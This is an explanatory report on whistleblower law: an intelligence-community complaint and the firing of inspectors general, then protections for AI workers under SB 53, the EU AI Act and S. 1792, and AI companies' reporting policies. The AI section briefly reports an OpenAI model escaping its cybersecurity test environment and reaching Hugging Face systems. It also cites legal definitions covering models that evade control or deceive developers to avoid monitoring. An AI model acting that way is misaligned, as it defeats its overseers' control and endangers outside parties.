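On June 9, after receiving new evidence, Johnson wrote a second memorandum. She now thought the first allegation did not appear credible, and still could not assess the second. The change did not affect the employee's right to go to Congress. Whistleblower Aid says neither the employee nor the lawyers heard of this memorandum until February 2026. If so, the office seems to have broken the rule that it must report each action within three days.

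Gabbard's office did not supply the directions, although the IC IG's office asked for them at least once a month. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes what officials told Christopher Fox, who became IC IG in October. Gabbard's general counsel said the complaint's complicated classification had contributed to the delay. In December, Gabbard said she had been unaware of the problem and promised directions "as soon as practicable".

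The Wall Street Journal revealed the complaint's existence on February 2, 2026. The next day, members of the "Gang of Eight" (the party leaders in both chambers and the heads of the two intelligence committees) were able to read it, but they could not take notes or keep a copy. This was 242 days after the employee had asked to contact the committees.

Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers* credits the press with forcing the release, but the dates make this less certain. Gabbard gave her final approval on January 30, three days before the first article, according to Fox's letter to Congress, as described in the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Press inquiries may still have prompted her approval, since reporters often ask officials for comment before they publish,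 but the employee's lawyers had also been pressing her since November.

Gabbard denied hiding the complaint and said that neither Johnson nor Fox had found it credible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Gabbard denies hiding whistleblower complaint*. She blamed the employee for including highly sensitive intelligence, which required the inspector general to keep the complaint in a safe. Fox agreed that the intelligence was exceptionally sensitive. According to PBS's *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, he also said that he would not have called the complaint urgent but respected his predecessor's decision.

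These points may justify careful handling, but they do not explain eight months without directions. Johnson had been unable to assess the second allegation and had not rejected it. The law also provides the direct route specifically for complaints that an inspector general has not found credible. And the employee needed directions because of secrecy.

Gabbard's lawyers said the delivery to the Gang of Eight had satisfied the law. They also warned that the employee or the employee's lawyer could face criminal charges for revealing classified information in a briefing, Newsday reported. On February 24, Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, wrote to Gabbard that the employee still had no directions. They added that her office had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the full intelligence report behind the complaint (Senator Mark Warner's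 office, 2026). They called the privilege claim unprecedented and asked whether the president himself had made it.

### Where a deadline made a difference

Both inspectors general met the 14-day limit. Johnson reached her decision 14 days after the employee completed the complaint. Maguire missed his seven-day limit in 2019, but the limit still helped because missing it made it clear that he was withholding the complaint. Atkinson notified Congress within about two weeks of writing to Maguire.

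In 2025, Gabbard's general counsel argued that the law sets no deadline for giving security directions, and Whistleblower Aid conceded that this might be "technically correct". An official can therefore hold up a complaint indefinitely by not replying. The employee's lawyers threatened to sue, but they would have had to overcome the ban on judicial review. A deadline, after which the employee could use a standard secure method set in advance, would remove most of the problem.

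The second safeguard was Congress, a recipient outside the Director's control. Congress could demand documents and question officials, and it did so effectively in 2019 once it knew that a complaint existed. But it depended on an inspector general to tell it. The duty to report unresolved disagreements also applied in 2025, but an inspector general must first decide that a delay has become a disagreement, and Gabbard's promise to help made that harder to conclude.

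Other parts of the process depended on officials' restraint. Earlier Directors had forwarded non-urgent complaints by custom, and Maguire was free to stop. Fox chose to stand by a decision he thought was mistaken. The process also depends on the inspector general's independence, which critics had begun to doubt before the employee finished filing. On May 9, 2025, Gabbard placed one of her advisers, Dennis Kirk, in the IC IG's office, where he continued to report to her. Her spokeswoman said he had found "overwhelming and intentional politicization" there. Whistleblower Aid includes the appointment in its chronology but does not allege that Kirk handled the complaint.

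### The dismissal of inspectors general

In January 2025, President Trump fired at least 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch of the Defense Department, whose office oversees the military's reprisal investigations. Storch and seven others sued. Under the Inspector General Act, a president may remove an inspector general but must give Congress 30 days' notice and a substantive, case-specific reason. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, the plaintiffs argued that Trump had done neither and asked to be reinstated with back pay.

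The Justice Department defended the president's power to dismiss the inspectors general, not the merits of each dismissal. Its lawyers argued that he could act "at any time and with no preconditions", as quoted in AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump*. They pointed out that the notice requirement and the removal power are in separate sentences.

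Judge Ana Reyes rejected that argument in September 2025. Spector quotes her as writing that it was "obvious" that Trump had violated the act. But she declined to reinstate the plaintiffs. According to CBS News, she reasoned that they had not shown irreparable harm and that Trump could lawfully remove them again by giving Congress 30 days' notice and a rationale. She did not decide whether the Constitution allows Congress to restrict removals in this way. In *District Court Ruling on Dismissal of IGs*, Mark Greenblatt, the dismissed inspector general of the Interior Department, welcomed the finding that Trump had broken the law.

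The ruling shows how little the act guarantees a reporter. A president who follows it exactly can still remove an inspector general a month after they open an unwelcome investigation. The required notice gives Congress time to object, but Congress can't use it to block the removal. When the president skipped the notice, the court's finding did not put anyone back in charge of the open cases.

The pressure continued after the first dismissals. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that Trump had fired nearly 20 inspectors general by June 2026. In 2025 the administration also put on hold funding for the council that supports inspectors general and examines complaints against them. The White House budget office justified the hold by calling inspectors general corrupt and partisan. *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’* (Katz and Alms, 2026) describes cancelled reports and deleted web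 pages as well as firings.

### Hegseth's orders on complaints

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth left the military's inspectors general in place but changed how they handle complaints. His September 2025 memorandum, with its seven-day credibility check, was part of a wider set of orders that also required inspectors general to identify people who repeatedly file complaints without credible evidence. In a speech to senior officers, Hegseth said complainers and poor performers had turned the process into a weapon. He promised an end to frivolous, anonymous and repeat complaints, and to the long investigations that stall careers.

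His concern about delay was reasonable, because military reprisal investigations have often taken more than a year, and a wrongly accused officer has to wait too. A few persistent complainants can also take up staff time that other cases need.

Lawmakers from both parties and good-government groups nevertheless expected the orders to discourage whistleblowers (Newhouse, 2025, *Hegseth, Vought actions heighten fears about inspector-general independence*). Hegseth also had a personal interest in the office's powers, because the department's inspector general was then examining his use of the messaging app Signal to discuss air strikes in Yemen.

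Older evidence on how complaints fail supports some of the critics' fears. An investigator told GAO that many complainants do not know what they have to show, so a quick decision based only on the written complaint will reject some people who could have supplied the missing facts in an interview. Anonymous complaints to the department's own hotline have led to many of its substantiated findings, which weakens the case against them.

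A rule about repeat complainants could also harm people whom the statute is meant to protect. A sergeant who reports false readiness records, then a retaliatory evaluation and then a lost promotion has filed three complaints about one chain of events. If the inspector general's office rejects the first for lack of evidence, it may be less willing to believe the next two. She can still write to Congress, and the military statute protects her if she does, but the member who receives her letter will probably ask the same inspector general's office to investigate.

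## Which laws protect AI workers who report a danger?

US military law protects a soldier who reports a serious danger to public safety even if nobody has broken a rule. Most laws that cover private employers protect only reports of illegal conduct, and an AI system can be dangerous without anyone breaking the law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a recent incident in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government body beforehand.

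The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees. Federal laws for private employers cover particular industries, such as railways and food processing, or particular wrongs, such as securities fraud. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception, but LawAI points out that Illinois also protects employees who in good faith report a danger to public health or safety.

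### California's general whistleblower law

Most companies that develop frontier models have their headquarters in California, so the most important statute for their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids retaliation against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation of federal, state or local law. The employee can report to a government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the violation. The statute also forbids company policies that prevent such reports.

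The state Attorney General runs a hotline for these reports and refers callers to the appropriate agency. Officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* criticises California's government channels for having no confidentiality requirements, but for the hotline this is true only after the initial review.

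Section 1102.5 does not cover independent contractors, whom AI companies often hire for safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are an employee, but few people would want to rely on that argument when deciding whether to report.

### What SB 53 added

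The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, which it defines as companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million count as large frontier developers and have extra duties. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only OpenAI and xAI as frontier developers from public information, and only OpenAI as a large one. Other companies have probably qualified since then by training newer models. Companies do not always publish how much computing power they use, so employees may not know whether the act covers their employer.

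The act also affects whistleblowers indirectly by making some unsafe conduct illegal, which any employee can then report under section 1102.5. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

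In the earlier example, a company releases a model after its own tests show that the model can help users make bioweapons. If a large developer's published framework rules out such a release, the release breaks the law and any employee may report it. If the framework allows it, an employee needs a law that protects people who report dangerous but legal conduct.

California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a danger under section 1107.1 of the Labor Code (text on FindLaw). They must reasonably believe that the developer's work creates a catastrophic risk that poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety.

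The definition of catastrophic risk has two parts, and a danger must meet both. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
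- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

These limits exclude some serious dangers. LawAI's analysis of a draft of the bill gave the example of a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives for terrorist attacks. The final text still excludes that danger, however many people might die. It also excludes cyberattacks that a human directs, hundreds of deaths spread over many separate incidents, and lawful activity by the federal government.

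An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face breach could argue that the model would evade control or carry out a cyberattack on its own. To be protected, the employee would also need reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, so they could predict the breach correctly and still lack protection because the likely damage was too small.

### Who can report, and to whom

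Only a "covered employee" can use the provision on catastrophic risk. According to FindLaw, this means an employee responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harm from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), injury from losing control of a model, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring.

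LawAI finds the definition unclear. It could include everyone who works on information security, because they help prevent the theft of model weights, or only the safety team members who handle catastrophic risks. A court may settle the question, but until then engineers have to guess whether they are covered before they report a danger.

Covered employees can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority or someone with authority over them. They can also report to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but only if that colleague is also a covered employee, which a company lawyer or human resources officer may not be. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law to the wrong office could lose protection, as FBI employees do when they report wrongdoing to human resources.

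The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The act also does not expressly protect an employee who goes to the press, even if the danger is imminent.

### The anonymous internal process

A large frontier developer must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month on the status of the investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those the reporter has accused.

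SB 53's monthly update requirement is stricter than the military rule, which requires inspectors general to notify the service member only once a case passes 180 days. But SB 53 sets no deadline for finishing an investigation, and a company might try to comply by repeating each month that the matter is under review.

The act also does not specify who should run the process, so much depends on each company's policy. LawAI warns that employees may hesitate to use a channel run by in-house lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. The act does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the person who reported, which may be easy if only a few specialists can use the channel.

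LawAI also points out that an employee can use the reporting process with only a good-faith belief, but the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. Someone who follows the procedure and honestly reports a danger on thin evidence may therefore have no claim if their name gets out and their employer retaliates.

### Proof, remedies and contracts

Like the law for civilian federal employees, SB 53 uses the contributing-factor test and requires the employer to prove its defence by clear and convincing evidence. This makes a retaliation claim easier to win than under the military rule.

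The employee can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would discourage other employees from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. The temporary order could be the act's most valuable remedy because it comes early. Service members generally get no early relief from a bad evaluation.

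An employee who wins under SB 53 can recover attorney's fees, but the right to damages is less certain. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (Bloomberg Government, 2026), two whistleblower lawyers criticise the act because, unlike other California whistleblower laws, it does not expressly authorise damages for economic harm or emotional distress. LawAI assumes that a successful employee would receive damages. SB 53's remedies add to those in other state laws, so an employee who can also sue under section 1102.5 is in a stronger position. The uncertainty matters most to someone who reported a danger that broke no law and can rely only on SB 53.

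The state can fine an employer up to $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in less than 11 minutes. The same company faces a penalty of up to $1 million if it fails to publish a document that SB 53 requires.

SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. This ban covers only reports to the listed recipients, although the Bloomberg Government article describes it as a ban on agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly. The act does not stop a company from asking staff to promise never to criticise it in public. San Francisco Public Press notes that it also does not mention threats to take back vested equity, which OpenAI used to obtain such promises.

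Trade secret law creates another problem for people who report lawful dangers. The federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets covers only reports of suspected violations of law, so it may not protect an engineer who gives the Attorney General secret test results about a lawful danger. Section 1107.1 provides no immunity of its own. If the company sued, the engineer could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation, but would still have to defend against it.

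### The case for and against the late amendments

Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to San Francisco Public Press. Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final votes, removed the protection for contractors, which also left outside red-teamers and auditors unprotected. The Assembly committee's analysis attributes the narrowing to an effort "to address opposition concerns". Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

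Some early supporters objected to the narrower definition. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, said it threatened transparency. Tracy Rosenberg of the advocacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage to qualify. The statute requires only reasonable cause, but she is right that the damage is hard to predict. An engineer may have good evidence that a model is escaping its controls but no good way to estimate whether it would injure 30 people or 300.

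SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk before any harm occurs, because the law defines such a risk as something that may happen in future. San Francisco Public Press also reported that the law generally protects employees only after harm has occurred, but this confuses catastrophic risks with critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, told the newspaper that employees could report before or after harm, which is right at least for dangers above the threshold. He said he could not recall the details of the late amendments.

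Sunny Gandhi of Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He argued that if the protections covered too many people, more people might use them unfairly against companies. He also took seriously the companies' fear of losing trade secrets and being "dragged in public".

Secrecy is a weak reason to exclude contractors. SB 53 protects reports to officials and superiors, and California's public records law exempts whistleblower reports that the Attorney General receives under the act. Adding contractors would not have given anyone a right to publish secrets. The concern about unfair claims is stronger, because even a mistaken claim takes time and money to defend against. But the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes baseless reports, and more outsiders are likely to have access to alarming test results. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported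 in December 2026 that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

Trade groups wanted to keep the older rule, which protects only reports of illegality. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that illegality is a clear standard for everyone, while researchers often disagree about what counts as a risk. Researchers do disagree, but section 1102.5 also protects people who reasonably but wrongly believe that something is illegal, so its standard is less clear than the groups suggested. The groups also wrote that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of dangers to public health or safety, but that law mainly concerns fraud.

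Companies themselves did not all take the same view. Anthropic supported SB 53 and cited its whistleblower protections among the reasons.

### The European Union's rules

Dangerous conduct by an AI company is more likely to be illegal in the European Union. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which include major accidents and loss of control. A company that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, and an employee can report it as a breach.

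The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects workers who report breaches of the AI Act, because Article 87 of the act extends the directive to those reports. Member states apply the directive through their own national laws. It covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff as well as current employees. It also protects relatives who could suffer retaliation at work, which LawAI considers important because both members of a couple often work in the AI industry.

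A reporter needs reasonable grounds to believe the information is true. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. The reporter can instead go directly to a public authority. The directive also protects some public disclosures, for example if the authorities fail to act in time or the public is in imminent danger.

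The reporter has less to prove than in California. Once the reporter shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the court presumes the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had justified grounds. In California, the reporter must first show that the report contributed to the harm.

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. On 24 November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, opened an online reporting tool. People can use it anonymously, in any official EU language, and can answer the office's follow-up questions through a secure inbox. But the directive's protection for reports about the AI Act began only on 2 August 2026, as did the Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models. For more than eight months, people who used the tool lacked this protection unless their report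 also concerned a breach of another EU law that the directive covered.

An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but the ban on retaliation works through the laws of EU member states, so someone who works in California for an American company probably cannot rely on it.

### The proposals in Congress

The leading U.S. federal proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792). Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at any company, whatever the size of its models.

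The bill would protect reports of violations of federal law connected with AI, failures to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, and security lapses that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology. It sets no minimum number of casualties. But the wording about danger concerns the company's response, so an employee would need to believe that the danger existed and reasonably believe that the company was handling it badly.

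The bill would protect an employee who reports to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague who the employee reasonably believes has authority to deal with the problem. An employee who is reasonably mistaken about a colleague's authority would therefore still be protected, but might not be under SB 53. The bill does not cover disclosures to the press. It also protects only "lawful" disclosures, so the limits on trade-secret immunity could narrow its protection too.

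Under the bill, a worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department, under procedures and burdens of proof taken from an aviation safety law. The contributing-factor test would apply. If the department issued no final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and have a jury trial. A worker who won would get reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation, including legal costs.

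The bill allows up to six years to file a lawsuit, but the lawsuit depends on a complaint to the Labor Department, which the aviation law gives workers only 90 days to make. Someone who missed that deadline could lose both options. The right to a jury also matters because the Labor Department has rarely upheld complaints under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which uses the same burdens of proof.

No contract, including an arbitration agreement, could waive the rights in the bill. The bill would also forbid discrimination in the terms of "post-employment", which might stop a company from threatening a former employee's equity because they made a protected report. The bill would not protect the former employee's right to criticise the company publicly.

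Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, submitted nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this is the proposal's best chance of a vote, because Congress treats the defence bill as must-pass. S. 1792 already covers contractors, though Sayidali and colleagues write that the amendment strengthens the proposal by adding them.

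The third proposal is part of a much broader bill, *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Obernolte dated 2 June. Sayidali and colleagues say that all three proposals get most of the essentials right, though the draft does so only "to an extent". These essentials include a reasonable-belief standard, protection for both internal and external reports, and a ban on clauses that commit workers to arbitration before any dispute arises. They consider S. 1792 the strongest of the three.

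None of these proposals was law in early December 2026. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed that by June 2026 the bill had not advanced since its referral to the Senate's health, education and labor committee in May 2025. Only one of the committee's 23 members had cosponsored it. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support the bill. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027. Congress was still working on the defence bill in December.

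The table compares the laws in force with S. 1792, whose terms the defence-bill amendment closely follows.

| | Labor Code 1102.5 | SB 53, section 1107.1 | EU directive and AI Act | S. 1792 (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Employees in California | Employees responsible for critical safety risks at frontier developers | Employees, contractors, shareholders, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
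| What they can report | Violations of any law | Catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53 | Breaches of the AI Act, including duties to reduce systemic risk | AI-related violations of federal law, poorly handled dangers and security lapses |
| Recipients | Government agencies, superiors, colleagues who can investigate | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, covered colleagues who can investigate | Internal channel or authorities; the public in some cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, superiors, colleagues who appear able to act |
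| Burden of proof | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer | Same | Employer must justify the harm once the reporter shows a report and harm | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence from the employer |
| Remedies | Damages, court orders, fine of up to $10,000 | Court orders and attorney's fees; damages uncertain | Interim relief and compensation under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation, legal costs |
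| Confidentiality agreements | Employers may not use policies to block protected reports | Developers may not use contracts to block protected reports | Agreements cannot waive the protection | Agreements cannot waive the protection |

### Enforcement so far

California passed SB 53 without clearly specifying who would enforce its whistleblower provisions, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Both the state's Department of Justice, which the Attorney General heads, and the Labor Commissioner could face costs. The department expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year for its duties under the act, and said it could not carry them out without extra money.

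It is also unclear what the state would do about a reported danger. LawAI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene if a company has broken no law, and no clear power for the Office of Emergency Services to make a company change its behaviour. No federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks either. So a covered employee could make a protected report to an office that cannot act on it. The three newest federal bills that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but Congress has not passed any of them.

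The federal government may also try to block SB 53. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to challenge state AI regulations in court and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them. The executive order cannot repeal SB 53, but a successful lawsuit could stop California from enforcing it.

Federal enforcement against restrictive contracts has weakened. A Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule bars companies from impeding people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency. Lawyers for OpenAI employees invoked that rule in 2024 against the company's exit agreements. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies, says the SEC has since put less emphasis on enforcing it. The guide still warns companies about retaliation lawsuits under section 1102.5 and New York law. It cites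 no case under SB 53, but the act was only three months old when the guide appeared.

California's Attorney General must publish SB 53's first official figures beginning on 1 January 2027, in an annual summary of the reports received from covered employees. The act does not require the summary to include the number of retaliation complaints or their outcomes, so it may not show how many employees lost their jobs after reporting.

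## What do AI companies' own channels promise, and who controls them?

California requires large frontier developers to have an anonymous internal reporting process but lets each company decide who runs it. An engineer who uses the process therefore relies largely on a policy that her employer wrote and can change. Among the leading American developers, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published their policies, and OpenAI did so after a public dispute over what its former employees could say.

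### The exit agreements of 2024

For several years, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Anyone who refused, or who signed and later broke the terms, risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case history by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI workers who raise concerns, traces the practice to 2017. It cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

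Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 without signing. In May he wrote online that the equity he had given up was about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. On 17 May the news site Vox published an investigation of the agreements, and the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the equity clause. Vox later reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it.

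OpenAI told former employees in a memo that it had never cancelled any vested equity. If that is true, the threat of cancellation kept people quiet without being carried out, and counting the employees who lost equity would not have revealed the problem. A count of military reprisals likewise does not include a soldier whose commander talked her out of writing to Congress.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing agreements that prevent criticism, to support a culture of open criticism, and not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks. They also asked for an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation.

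In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC, the federal securities regulator. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan summarised the complaint in a letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024). The whistleblowers alleged that the non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also objected to the secrecy of the agreements and to a clause that made employees waive the payments Congress offers to whistleblowers. OpenAI insisted it had never tried to bar reports to regulators, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* AIWI found no public record of any SEC action on the complaint.

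### What the companies changed

OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit agreements. It also promised to release former employees from the old clause, unless the company had also agreed not to disparage them. Five people have said publicly that it released them. In October 2024 it published its Raising Concerns Policy. The policy describes an anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, which had opened that spring, before the dispute became public.

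Anthropic had used similar terms in its severance agreements. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said in July 2024 that the company had been removing them since June and would not enforce the old ones. Anthropic has since added a commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. In the July 2026 version, the company promises that no non-disparagement clause will stop employees from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

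Meta is still enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who wrote a critical memoir, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an assessment of nine AI developers by the Future of Life Institute, an AI risk nonprofit. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Her case is not about AI safety, but Meta's AI researchers can see what may happen to former staff who speak publicly.

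OpenAI has not accepted the open letter's request about confidential information. In the statement accompanying its current policy, OpenAI (2026) still forbids current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. It cites the technology's implications for national security.

### OpenAI's two procedures

The first published policy, from OpenAI (2024), treated AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies. In the much broader version of January 2026, OpenAI (2026) invites any good-faith concern that its technology could harm customers, third parties or society, including concerns about lawful conduct. Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company can use the channel. The policy explicitly covers former employees only in an appendix for the European Union.

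OpenAI's policy has separate procedures for misconduct and safety concerns. Suppose an engineer learns that her team is about to launch a model without finishing its safety tests. If she alleges that a manager deliberately broke company policy, she is reporting misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns investigators, who collect documents and interview those involved. She should get an update within 30 days.

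If she says instead that the tests are inadequate, she is raising a safety concern. The Compliance team consults experts on the subject and asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. It can leave the decision with the people already making it or pass the concern to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review "is not considered a formal investigation". The policy sets no deadline for the review and promises only that Compliance will tell her when the review ends.

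This procedure should work well if the decision-makers have missed something. It helps less if they knew about the danger and accepted it, because Compliance can close the matter without judging whether the decision was sound. The engineer cannot appeal, and the policy warns that not every concern will be resolved to an employee's "complete satisfaction".

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. But its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", and a manager who wrote a vindictive review would describe it that way. Military complaints most often fail because investigators accept this kind of explanation. The policy does not specify which side has to prove its case.

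Under OpenAI's policy, staff may report to a regulator, a law-enforcement agency or Congress without telling the company first. OpenAI also lists California's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues. But it classes unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. Only the policy's EU appendix describes the limited circumstances in which the law may protect someone who goes public.

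### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its policy on reporting and retaliation in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) calls it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not made public. According to Anthropic's transparency page, employees can raise other safety concerns in a general forum or through an emergency alert system.

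An employee who thinks the scaling policy itself is too weak therefore has no breach to report. The company can also change what counts as a breach by rewriting the policy, as it did in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised the new version for retreating from earlier commitments to pause development.

Reports at Anthropic can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who also approves decisions to develop or deploy models and interprets the scaling policy. The officer may therefore receive a complaint about a decision he or she approved. Anthropic has reduced this conflict by offering at least one other recipient, an executive who does not report to the officer. If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. In the version that AIWI described in December, such reports went to Anthropic's president. The scaling policy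 has no similar rule for reports about the chief executive, who makes the final decision on risk assessments with the officer.

Anthropic's board gets a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, whether or not the company has upheld them. At OpenAI, the board hears about a safety concern only if someone decides to escalate it. Anthropic also promises to investigate promptly, with no fixed deadline, and to commission an outside review about once a year. The reviewer checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether it reached the right result.

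### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies publish no whistleblowing policy. Google has a public code of conduct that names reporting channels and forbids retaliation. Meta's code of conduct mentions a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy that the public cannot access. xAI has said only that its employees are protected if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. Neither Google nor xAI explained in a survey why it kept its policy private, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

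Most of what outsiders know about these policies comes from the companies' answers to such surveys. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) questioned developers in late 2025, Google gave the most complete answers. It said it acknowledges concerns within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. It also said that people who report concerns may go to regulators if it misses a deadline. In Fortune (2025), the institute's president, Max Tegmark, cited Google's openness about its whistleblower policy as an improvement.

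A company's survey answers are weaker evidence than its published policy. The survey asked whether companies protect disclosures to outsiders, such as regulators and journalists, if internal channels fail. OpenAI chose the answer for full protection, but its note on that answer mentioned only government agencies. Readers could check OpenAI's answer against its policy, but they cannot check Google's answer this way.

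Meta told the institute in 2026 that it was developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic risk and breaches of its AI safety framework. All reports would ultimately go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Unless the final procedure includes an exception, an engineer's report objecting to a decision by the Chief AI Officer would also go to that officer.

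The table compares the channels for safety concerns. The entries for OpenAI and Anthropic come mainly from their published policies, and those for the other three mainly from survey answers. All five companies say they accept anonymous reports.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | Yes, for breaches of its scaling policy | No | No | No |
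| Safety concerns covered | Any good-faith concern about harm | Breaches of the scaling policy; a forum for the rest | Legal breaches, breaches of its safety framework, other credible concerns | Catastrophic risk and breaches of its framework (planned) | Violations of law |
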